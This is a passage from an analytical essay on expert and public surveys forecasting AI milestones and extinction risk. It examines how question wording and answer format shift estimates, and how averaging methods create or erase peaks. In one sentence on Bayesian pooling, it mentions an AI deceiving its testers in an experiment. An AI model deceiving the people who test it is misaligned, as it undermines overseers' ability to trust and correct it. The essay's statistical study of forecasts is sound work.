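Adamczewski's contrast between the two questions therefore appears even without separate camps of respondents. This is only an estimate, since it combines medians from separate answers instead of using each person's own range, and it leaves out respondents who gave probabilities. But it explains why a change of wording can remove the peaks. On the occupation question, people disagreed far more about the date, relative to their own stated uncertainty, than they did on the task question.

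The FAOL respondents may have been less sure than they claimed. Haran, Moore and Morewedge found that people who name a range directly tend to make it too narrow. If the respondents' real uncertainty, measured in factors, was three times as wide as their answers imply, r would fall to about 1 and the two peaks would disappear.

### What the fitted curves add

The histograms for 2080 and 2100 depend on fitted curves. For people who gave probabilities, the last point used to fit the curve was 50 years away, in 2073, so their values for 2080 and 2100 are extrapolated.

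Even a curve that fits a respondent's answers well can push them into a cluster. Suppose a respondent expects a 10% chance of FAOL within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 35. A gamma distribution matches all three almost perfectly, but it gives a 99.5% chance by 2080, which is 57 years after the survey. The respondent left a 10% chance for "later than 35 years, or never", and the curve puts nearly all of it before 2080. Gamma curves always approach 100%, so they can't represent someone who thinks there is a real chance that full automation will never be feasible.

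People at the other end gave FAOL a 0% chance even within 50 years. If all three of a person's answers are zero, any curve that starts to rise after 2073 fits equally well, so that person's fitted probability for 2100 is more or less arbitrary.

The high cluster for FAOL also seems to come mainly from one format. Of the people asked for probabilities, at most 15% gave FAOL more than a 60% chance by 2073. Of the people asked for dates, between 15% and 50% said the chance would reach 90% by 2080 or earlier. Adamczewski's histograms combine the two formats, so part of the apparent disagreement among researchers comes from two random halves of the sample answering in different formats.

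The gamma curves also limit what we can infer from the later histograms. If experts disagreed only about dates, the low cluster would shrink over time, while any experts who reject the whole idea of full automation would stay near zero. The low cluster does shrink to a tail by 2500, but this doesn't show that the disagreement is only about dates, because a gamma curve eventually approaches 100% even for someone who thinks full automation will never happen.

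### Later surveys

These opinions date from 2023 and were already changing quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved 48 years earlier for FAOL and 13 years earlier for HLMI. If forecasts have kept moving earlier, a histogram of new answers for 2100 could show a later stage of the sequence, with most people near certainty. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* of October 2025 still listed the results as coming soon.

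LEAP's spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence avoids some of ESPAI's ambiguity because its definition covers both occupations and tasks and explicitly excludes physical work. Under this definition, from the Forecasting Research Institute, AGI must cover every mainly non-physical occupation and at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The median year, if it happens, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

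The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 50%), and it reaches 50% around 2057. That is ten years after ESPAI's date for HLMI and almost sixty years before its date for FAOL. A question can evidently mention occupations without pushing forecasts into the next century. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording, though, because the panel, the date and the capability threshold all differ.

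LEAP also gives some idea of r outside ESPAI. Murphy and colleagues found a nearly even split between individual uncertainty and disagreement, which makes r about 1. A group with that r would spread its probabilities for a middle year fairly evenly. The figure is an average over many kinds of question, so the answers to a particular question could still have two peaks.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) later tested both answer formats on another subject in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain. People's median dates did not differ significantly between the formats (p = .882), so the effect in ESPAI does not always appear. The raw answers still differed for the distant future. The median researcher who gave probabilities put the chance by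 2100 at 70%, while the median researcher who gave dates named 2100 as the year of a 90% chance. People who gave dates couldn't answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made those forecasts too early.

The probabilities for 2100 were also very spread out. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a distribution with a single peak can't have a standard deviation above 33.3 points. The standard deviation was 34.5 points for the researchers' answers and 36.5 for the public's. Chance could explain why the researchers' figure is slightly above the limit, but it is unlikely to explain the public's. Rounding to 0% and 100% may have increased the spread in both groups.

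Dreksler and colleagues asked separately for the probability that AI will never have such experiences. Researchers' median answer was 10%, but their mean was 29%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. Unlike people who expect a late date, this minority would give a low probability of AI having such experiences by any year, however distant.

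## How estimates of extinction change between percentages and odds

A 2% chance is the same as a 1-in-50 chance, so someone with a settled belief should give matching answers whether asked for a percentage or for odds. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about human extinction in both forms, the typical answers differed by a factor of more than half a million.

### The experiment with college graduates

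Alongside the XPT, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that finds survey participants. They came mostly from Britain and the United States, according to Williams. The institute first asked them for percentages.

A follow-up survey asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It also showed them the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

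| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | Lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

(Some retellings pair the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, which compares all causes with AI alone and doubles the effect.)

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270. The first answers had also looked sensible, since the graduates' 5% for extinction from any cause fell between the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for the tournament's experts (6%) and superforecasters (1%). The institute's research director, interviewed in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), thinks this should make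 people pause before trusting the tournament's own figures.

The median for AI hardly changed relative to the median for all causes, going from 40% of it in the first survey to 50% in the second. The graduates may have been fairly consistent about how AI compares with other dangers, but not about how large any of them is.

The medians also don't show how many people changed their answers. Half of the graduates had answered 5% or more in the first survey. The median could have dropped to 1 in 15 million even if nearly all of them had kept their answers, as long as the other half switched to tiny probabilities.

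### Why the answers fell

The follow-up changed both how the probability was written and what information people saw beforehand, so we can't tell which mattered more. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested testing the two changes separately. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and another would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five.

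Asking for percentages may push answers up because people tend to think in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million has to choose between 0%, which sounds like certainty, and 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. But AI Impacts points out that rounding a tiny number this way would give 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how it would give 5%. Rounding alone therefore can't explain the graduates' first answer for all causes.

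People may also choose a number for how it sounds. Another reader of the announcement observed that we mostly see percentages for events with a 5% to 95% chance, such as election results, and odds for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery. To that reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a one-in-a-thousand chance feels high. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

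Polls of the American public suggest that Khan isn't unusual. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15% and the mean was 26%. In an earlier survey by the same group, 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely" in the next ten years, and 46% said the same about the next 50 years. If the two samples held similar views, quite a few people may think that "not at all likely" and "10%" describe the same risk.

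The examples could have lowered the graduates' answers by anchoring them. In later work, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people gave the lowest number that remained. Karger suggests that these people may be badly calibrated, or that they may be trying to say the risk is very low and choosing the closest number listed. In the second case, they really do believe the risk is very low, but the specific number they gave came from the list.

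Examples can also inform people, and they don't always lower estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the right answer of around 1 in 50,000. This is weak evidence because it is only one guess, and there are past records of deaths from stings but not of human extinction.

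Asking the question may also distort the answer. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a long-known instability in which people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about the event. If that happened here, the first survey may have inflated the graduates' estimates, and the second may have brought them back down or pushed them too low.

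### Where a skeptic appears on the chart

Answers of 1% and one in a million look the same on a percentage chart but are 9.2 units apart in log-odds. The choice of format can therefore change the number of peaks on a log-odds chart.

Suppose half of a group gives estimates around 1% and the other half around 20%, with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds within each half. The two centers are 3.2 units apart, which is too close to produce two peaks. If the group is then asked for odds, and the lower half switches to around one in a million while the other half still answers about 1 in 5, the centers are 12.4 units apart and the chart shows two separate peaks. If the new format instead divided everyone's odds by the same number, the whole hump would move to the left without changing shape. The graduates' medians are consistent with either kind of change.

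Asking for percentages can also cluster answers at one value. In the poll where the median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, according to Rethink Priorities (2024). One percent is the smallest whole percentage that doesn't mean "impossible", so people whose estimates are all small but very different may all answer 1%.

### Whether experts are as easy to move

As of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, so the case for expecting a smaller effect among them is based on what people know about these groups. The institute employee who thought experts' considered views would protect them also expected superforecasters to be less easily confused, because they are more fluent with probabilities.

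Fluency with probabilities may not prevent this effect. In an experiment published in 1948, professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology overvalued small probabilities and undervalued large ones, just as students did. Even a much smaller shift than the public's could nearly erase the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The reader who debated the employee imagined that asking for odds might lower superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction would then fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the AI experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000.

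Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply "at some scale" to the AI researchers in ESPAI. But AI Impacts doubts that it is a big issue, noting that many respondents gave probabilities much too high to be failed attempts at expressing a tiny one. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

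If people who gave low answers meant much smaller probabilities, the median could change far more than the mean. At most 59% of respondents answered below 10%. Even if all of them had meant zero, the mean on the version of the question that most people saw would have dropped from 16.2% by less than 6 points. But at least half of the people who saw that version answered 5% or less, and if they had all meant one in a million, the median would be one in a million too. AI Impacts concedes that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, which wouldn't affect the median as long as the people who answered 5% meant it.

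AI Impacts also argues that if examples of rare events changed people's minds, those who had thought a lot about advanced AI would give lower numbers, since they would already have come across such examples. Instead, they give similar or somewhat higher numbers. But people who read about AI risk are more likely to see other people's p(doom), usually as a percentage, than the odds of death by lightning. AI Impacts makes stronger points when it says that, to its knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more reliable.

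Accuracy is easier to study on questions with known answers. In 2023 the institute planned to test whether top forecasters, with good incentives, can judge tiny probabilities consistently, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. It was also trying out comparisons, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. A reader suggested asking for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, for instance), then narrowing it down. By the time of Karger's interview, his colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on such methods. A few hundred people had given forecasts, and some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger didn't know whether that would hold up.

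*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that asking the same panel repeatedly, as LEAP does, could separate real updating from noise. Repetition can't expose an error that the format adds every time, but LEAP may still help, because one of its researchers has said that the panel also includes tests of framing and of the setting in which people answer. The most useful test here would be to have a random half of the experts answer in odds.

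### ESPAI's questions about extinction

The best evidence for stability comes from the 2023 ESPAI, in which AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the stated cause and in whether they had a time limit.

| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
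|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The same people's median for "extremely bad" outcomes on the five-outcome question was also 5%. AI Impacts concludes that the typical researcher gives extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance, however the question is asked.

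The answers are close but not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so the second question should have drawn lower estimates than the first. It drew higher ones, and the medians in 2022 were also 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. Naming a specific cause apparently makes the danger easier to imagine, as listing particular causes of death does. The 100-year limit made little difference. Respondents may think the danger will come within a century if it comes at all, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

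Estimates differed by a factor of two between wordings, far less than the factor of 600,000 between formats. But all four ESPAI questions asked for percentages, and none showed respondents the odds of rare events. If percentages inflate estimates of small risks, they inflate all four answers, so the answers could agree with one another and still be too high. The graduates' first answers also seemed reassuringly close to the experts'. Format affected AI researchers' forecasts for HLMI too, with earlier arrival predicted when they gave dates.

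### The dispute over the survey

Critics of ESPAI mostly object to its questions' assumptions, its choice of respondents and its funding, rather than to the format of its answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part after reading the questions. He thinks many of them adopt the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, and he objects that some tell respondents to assume that HLMI will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it, because the survey never said how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face points out that AI Impacts did not invite authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. Others distrust the survey's funding, some of which comes from organizations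 that support work on AI's existential risks.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers believe the risk is a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She adds that she has also written about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. AI Impacts also defends the sample, noting that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median answer was 5% both for respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines and for everyone else.

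That answers the charge that worried people flooded the survey well, but it answers Dietterich less fully. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. His complaint about viewpoint also resembles Morris's point that people give too much weight to an unlikely danger once someone asks them to think about it. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents about everyday harms such as misinformation before it mentioned extinction, but every respondent eventually had to consider extinction.

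AI Impacts agrees with its critics that the wording "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is a limitation, because it includes futures in which people survive. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. News reports that gave AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity didn't mention that the question also covered disempowerment. The XPT asked about extinction alone, so a researcher could answer 5% in ESPAI and 1% in the XPT without contradiction.

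## How averaging the answers creates or removes peaks

Hundreds of people may answer a survey question, but news reports usually give one number or curve. To produce it, an analyst has to choose a formula for combining the answers. Depending on the formula, the same answers can produce a group forecast with one peak or two, even if every respondent wrote exactly what they believe.

### Four ways to combine forecasts

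The linear pool is the ordinary average. If forecaster i gives an event the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to 1, then

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

For a date or a quantity, the linear pool averages the heights of the forecasters' probability curves at each value.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the heights fᵢ(x) of the curves instead:

logarithmic pool ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

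The analyst then rescales the result to add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as averaging the forecasters' log-odds, or taking the geometric mean of their odds.

The median is the middle answer. Quantile averaging works with dates instead of probabilities. The analyst averages the years by which each person sees a 10% chance, and does the same for every other percentage α:

Q(α) = w₁Q₁(α) + w₂Q₂(α) + … + wₙQₙ(α)

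Adamczewski calls methods that combine probabilities for a given year vertical, and methods that combine years for a given probability horizontal. He noticed that the vertical and horizontal medians agree and suspected a theorem, but had no proof. For an odd number of forecasters, the proof is short. The median probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the forecasters give at least 30% by 2050, which is also exactly when the median date for a 30% chance is 2050 or earlier. With an even number, analysts usually average the two middle answers, and the vertical and horizontal medians can then differ.

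### Two experts who disagree about a date

Suppose one expert expects a breakthrough around 2035 and another around 2055. Each forecast is a bell curve with the same standard deviation, s. Measure time from the midpoint, 2045, so that the experts' means lie at −d and +d. The linear pool is then proportional to

exp(−x²/(2s²)) × cosh(xd/s²)

and it is level wherever

x = d × tanh(xd/s²)

The midpoint, x = 0, is always a solution. The right side has a slope of d²/s² there and flattens further away, so it meets the left side at two more points, which are the two peaks, exactly when d is greater than s. Since the means are 2d apart, the linear pool has two peaks exactly when the means are more than 2s apart, which is the rule of two standard deviations from earlier sections.

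In the logarithmic pool, the square root of the product of the two curves is proportional to exp(−x²/(2s²)). That is a single bell curve centered on 2045, with the same standard deviation as each expert's, however far apart the experts are. Quantile averaging gives the same curve in this case. With s at 4 years, the forecasts look like this:

| Forecast | Within 4 years of 2035 | Within 4 years of 2045 | Within 4 years of 2055 |
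|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 68% | 7% | 0% |
| Second expert | 0% | 7% | 68% |
| Linear pool | 34% | 7% | 34% |
| Logarithmic pool | 7% | 68% | 7% |

The linear pool looks like the forecast of someone who thinks the breakthrough will come either early or late, although each expert expects only one of these. Pooling the forecasts logarithmically instead makes the experts appear to agree confidently on years that both consider unlikely.

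Disagreement alone doesn't give a linear pool two peaks. If each expert's forecast is a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the means across a large panel form a bell curve with standard deviation t, the linear pool is a single, wider bell curve with variance s² + t². A second peak requires a gap in the panel's opinions or two peaks in individual forecasts.

The two rooms from the beginning show how averaging affects forecasts over categories. In the unanimous room, every formula returns the shared forecast of 45% triumph, 10% middling and 45% disaster. The linear pool gives the same result for the divided room, with its 50 optimists (90%, 10%, 0%) and 50 pessimists (0%, 10%, 90%). But the logarithmic pool gives 0% to any outcome that someone in the room gave 0%, which rules out both triumph and disaster. The middling outcome therefore gets 100%, although everyone in the room gave it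 10%.

Zeros have this effect because the logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasts together, and anything multiplied by zero is zero. If everyone in the divided room moved one percentage point from the outcome they thought most likely to the opposite extreme, the pool would change to 33%, 35% and 33%. The median is fragile in a different way, because adding one optimist would change it to 90%, 10% and 0%, the same result as if only the optimists had been asked.

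Medians also need not add up to 100%. ESPAI's medians for the five long-run outcomes of advanced AI add up to 75%. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues report averages instead of medians for such questions.

### Two experts who disagree about an event

Pooling forecasts of a yes-or-no event gives a single probability, which can't show two peaks. In a project on disagreement about AI risk, the median forecast was 20% in a worried group and 0.12% in a skeptical group. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is 10.1%. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.25 and 0.0012, is 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. The two results differ by a factor of about six, and neither is close to either group's median.

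The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher forecast. If the skeptics lowered their forecast tenfold, to 0.012%, the arithmetic mean would fall from 10.06% to 10.01%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%. If the worried group instead lowered its forecast tenfold, from 20% to 2%, the arithmetic mean would fall to 1.1%. A reader who sees "the average expert says 10%" therefore learns a lot about the worried group's forecast but almost nothing about how low the skeptics' forecast is.

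### What each formula preserves

Linear pools respect agreement about totals. Suppose one expert gives 18% to extinction and 2% to a lesser disaster, while another gives 2% and 18%. Both think there is a 20% chance of some disaster. The linear pool gives 10% to each kind, so the total is still 20%. The logarithmic pool gives 6.5% to each, so the total falls to 13%, although nobody on the panel holds that view. If the form had offered only "disaster" and "no disaster", the logarithmic pool would have been 20%. The way a form divides the outcomes can therefore affect a logarithmic pool even when it has no effect on the respondents. (The statistician Dennis Lindley argued in 1983 that this requirement about totals is itself flawed.)

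Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether Bayesian updating on shared evidence happens before or after it. Suppose both groups learn something that is ten times as probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is if AI isn't. Updating raises the 20% forecast to 71% and the 0.12% forecast to 1.2%. The next table compares pooling these new forecasts with pooling the old ones and then updating the result.

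| Formula | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 36% | 53% |
| Logarithmic pool | 15% | 15% |

With the logarithmic pool, updating on new evidence before or after pooling gives the same result, so the group behaves like one person who follows Bayes' rule. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that only logarithmic pools have this property. But the property depends on all the experts agreeing on how strong the new evidence is, and in the debate about AI people often disagree about that. For example, an AI that deceives its testers in an experiment may alarm one researcher but not another.

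Both linear and logarithmic pooling can also be defended on grounds of accuracy. *Aggregating for accuracy* (2022) offers such an argument for linear pooling. In the simplest argument of this kind, each forecast's penalty is its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Whether or not the event happens, the linear pool's penalty is smaller than the members' average penalty by exactly the variance of their probabilities. The logarithmic pool has the same kind of guarantee if the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Since each formula has its guarantee under a different measure of error, these arguments don't settle which is better.

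### Underconfidence and extremizing

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Murphy and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), who showed that a linear pool (a weighted average) of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated. The pool is usually not confident enough.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each get an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. If both clues point to the event, each forecaster says 80%. Together, the clues make the odds 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. The linear and logarithmic pools both stay at 80%, because averaging ignores the fact that the forecasters know different things.

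Some analysts therefore extremize the pool, which means raising the pooled odds to a power, *a*, greater than 1. In the example, *a* = 2 gives the correct 94%. If both forecasters had seen the same clue, the right power would be 1. AI experts read many of the same papers, so the right power for them may be only slightly above 1, but it is hard to measure without a record of past forecasts.

Extremizing also needs a starting point, the probability that everyone would give before seeing their own evidence. Raising the odds to a power pushes forecasts away from 50%, which makes sense only if 50% is that starting point. In general,

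extremized log-odds = start + a × (pooled log-odds − start)

Extremizing with a = 2 from a starting probability of 50% lowers the pooled 1.7% forecast for AI catastrophe to 0.03%. With a starting probability of 0.1%, it raises the forecast to 23%, because the experts' evidence has evidently moved their estimates above that starting point. Extremizing can't settle the dispute between skeptics and worriers because they disagree about where to start.

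### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared ways of pooling forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized geometric mean of odds, which raises the mean to a power, had the smallest squared error. The best power was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median.

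A later analysis used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts. The typical question had 78 forecasters. Smaller numbers in the table are better. The weighted pools give more weight to recent forecasts.

| Pool | Squared error, unweighted | Squared error, weighted | Log penalty, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
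| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized (a = 2.5) | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

The geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean and the median on every measure. Extremizing it made almost no difference to the squared error but worsened the log penalty, which is large for confident mistakes. The gap was smaller on 330 newer questions, where the arithmetic mean scored 0.094 and the geometric mean of odds scored 0.090.

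Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every pool by more than switching formulas did. Weights based on past performance are harder to get right. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* describes the "forecast combination puzzle", in which estimates of who deserves more weight are often so noisy or biased that a plain unweighted pool does best. The success of Cooke's method, which weights experts by their answers to test questions, is more notable given this difficulty.

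The choice of formula matters little when everyone gives moderate probabilities. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities and the geometric mean of their odds performed about equally well. In simulated groups whose answers mostly fall between 10% and 90%, the two formulas usually differ by no more than 3 percentage points. When the answers range from 0.7% to 99.2%, the gap can reach 18 points.

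Forecasts of human extinction from AI are even more extreme than that, so the choice of formula matters a great deal. But the track record comes from questions that resolve soon, where people who say 0.1% too often lose points and can learn from it. Nobody has received such feedback about human extinction. The geometric mean of odds treats a forecast of one in a million as very strong evidence, and the Metaculus results don't show that extinction forecasts deserve that much weight.

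### Whether to combine at all

The better formula also depends on why people disagree. Suppose the worried group and the skeptics rely on two rival theories of how advanced AI will behave, and exactly one is right. By the ordinary rules of probability, someone who gives each theory a 50% chance should put the probability of catastrophe at 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%, or 10.1%, which is the linear pool. If the groups share a theory but have seen different evidence, the logarithmic pool is more natural, perhaps with some extremizing.

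The 50% in that calculation needs a justification. The share of a panel that accepts a theory depends partly on whom the organizers invited, and it may differ from the chance that the theory is true.

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argues that when experts' opinions are hard to combine, analysts should look for another kind of policy analysis. Writing about climate change, he complains that analysts too often work as if they were preparing a cost-benefit calculation for a benevolent world dictator, who would need one number for everything. Real governments and companies have different interests and powers, and he thinks narrower analyses would give them more robust results. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* also treats combining expert judgments as sensible only in some cases.

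For AI, an analyst could follow Keith's advice by looking for measures that make sense at both 20% and 0.12%. Cheap monitoring of dangerous AI abilities might qualify, while a long worldwide halt to AI development might be justified only at 20%. But a government deciding whether to impose such a halt has to weigh the two views, and an analyst who refuses to publish a combined number leaves that weighing to someone else.

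### Means and medians in ESPAI

Earlier analysts of ESPAI used the linear pool, averaging everyone's probability for each year. Adamczewski compared it with the median. The two already differ in the raw answers from people who gave probabilities:

| Chance in 2023 that machines can do | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Every task within 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| Every task within 40 years | 55% | 50% |
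| Every occupation within 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| Every occupation within 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| Every occupation within 50 years | 25% | 10% |

The mean is higher here because a minority gives high probabilities. For distant years it is lower, because most people are nearly certain and a doubtful minority pulls it down. In the linear pool, the chance that machines can do every occupation doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

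The median largely ignores these minorities, so it rises later and then faster. For all six milestones that Adamczewski plotted, the median gave a more concentrated forecast than the mean. The median can therefore make a divided group look confident. If 51 people say 2% and 49 say 98%, the median is 2% and the mean is 49%. If two people switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98%, but the mean rises only to 51%. When the answers form two clusters, as they do for the automation of all occupations by 2080, the mean can land between them, where there are few answers, and the median may land in the larger cluster.

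Averaging dates doesn't work because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. Even for the task question, the mean number of years until the chance reached 50% was 1,310, while the median was 20.

The geometric mean of odds fails too, because so many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, a single 100% makes it 100%, and having both makes it undefined. For nearly every year, some of the fitted curves are also indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Rounding can push the result toward 100%, because standard software can store a probability of one in a billion billion but rounds one minus that number to exactly 1. An extremely confident "yes" can therefore make the pooled forecast 100%, while an equally confident "no" doesn't make it 0%.

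One repair is to winsorize the answers. With a cutoff of 10%, for example, this raises every answer below 10% to 10% and lowers every answer above 90% to 90%. But the result depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose 60 people answer 0% and 40 answer 50%. The geometric mean of odds is 21% with a cutoff of 10%, 6% with a cutoff of 1%, and 1.6% with a cutoff of 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of the original answers is 20%.

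Adamczewski found a similar match in the real data, where the arithmetic mean roughly equals the geometric mean of odds with cutoffs at 10% and 90%, for both tasks and occupations. Using the arithmetic mean is therefore like ignoring how far below 10% or above 90% an answer lies. He considers this an extreme degree of distrust of such answers, and points out that the survey asked half of the respondents for the years of a 10% and a 90% chance.

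Some distrust is reasonable, however, because many of the zeros are probably rounded. The right cutoff depends on what the zeros mean, which the survey didn't ask. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He is much surer that charts should also show the range of individual answers. The narrow band around the average curve in earlier charts showed how precisely the survey had measured the average. A band covering 95% of individual forecasts would fill almost the whole chart.

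### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

A linear pool is also the forecast of a person picked at random from the panel. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, in *Measuring Uncertainty of A Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that policymakers should measure the uncertainty of a combined forecast in this way, which counts disagreement as part of it. If Y is the outcome and I is the randomly chosen forecaster, the addition rule for yes-or-no events becomes

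Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I])

The first term is the average of the forecasters' own variances, and the second is the variance of their means. For the experts who expect a breakthrough in 2035 and 2055, the terms are 4² = 16 and 10² = 100, so disagreement makes up 86% of the total variance. The logarithmic pool has a variance of only 16 because it leaves out disagreement.

Murphy and colleagues fit each LEAP forecaster's answers with a beta curve if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma curve if it has only one. Neither curve can have two peaks inside the range, so two such peaks in the pooled chart would have to come from disagreement between forecasters.

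Across all LEAP questions, 49% of the uncertainty comes from people's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them, and this within-person share varies only moderately from question to question. It is 53% for the question about what portion of American ride-hailing trips self-driving cars will provide in 2030. For the question about AI-discovered drugs' portion of new drug sales, it is 41% for 2030 and 48% for 2040. For the question about the portion of work hours that will involve generative AI, it falls from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, while the pool's standard deviation grows from 5.7 to 22 percentage points. People were less sure about 2030 than about 2025, but the disagreement between their central forecasts grew proportionally more.

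Murphy and colleagues say that their pooled curves show what "the average expert" predicts. That wording is easy to misread, because when individual experts' uncertainty and the disagreement between them contribute equally to a pooled curve, the curve is wider than the typical expert's forecast.

In their study of the American economy, Karger and colleagues further split the variance into variance within scenarios of AI progress and variance between them. They then divide each part into people's individual uncertainty and the disagreement between people. The table shows each component's share of the variance for economic growth and for labor force participation.

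| Forecast | Uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth in 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, growth in 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists, labor force in 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| AI experts, labor force in 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

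Uncertainty within people makes up about 80% of the variance in the economists' forecasts, so these economists are not two confident camps. For the AI experts' labor force forecasts, disagreement between people makes up more than 60% of the variance. Disagreement about which AI scenario will happen makes up very little of the variance in any of the forecasts. Cunningham (2025) concluded the opposite, that people disagree about future AI rather than about economics. But two people who both imagine "rapid progress" may picture different AI systems, and the method would count that as a disagreement about economics.

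The economists' 80% and LEAP's 49% are not directly comparable. Economic growth has a long public record, which keeps central forecasts close together, while nobody has decades of data on AI-discovered drugs.

A person's forecast can have two peaks even when most of the total variance is uncertainty within people. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. Their standard deviations within a scenario are below one point, so each forecast has two clear peaks. Yet about 86% of the total variance counts as uncertainty within people. For the real economists, the scenarios overlap so much that the pooled forecast doesn't show such peaks.

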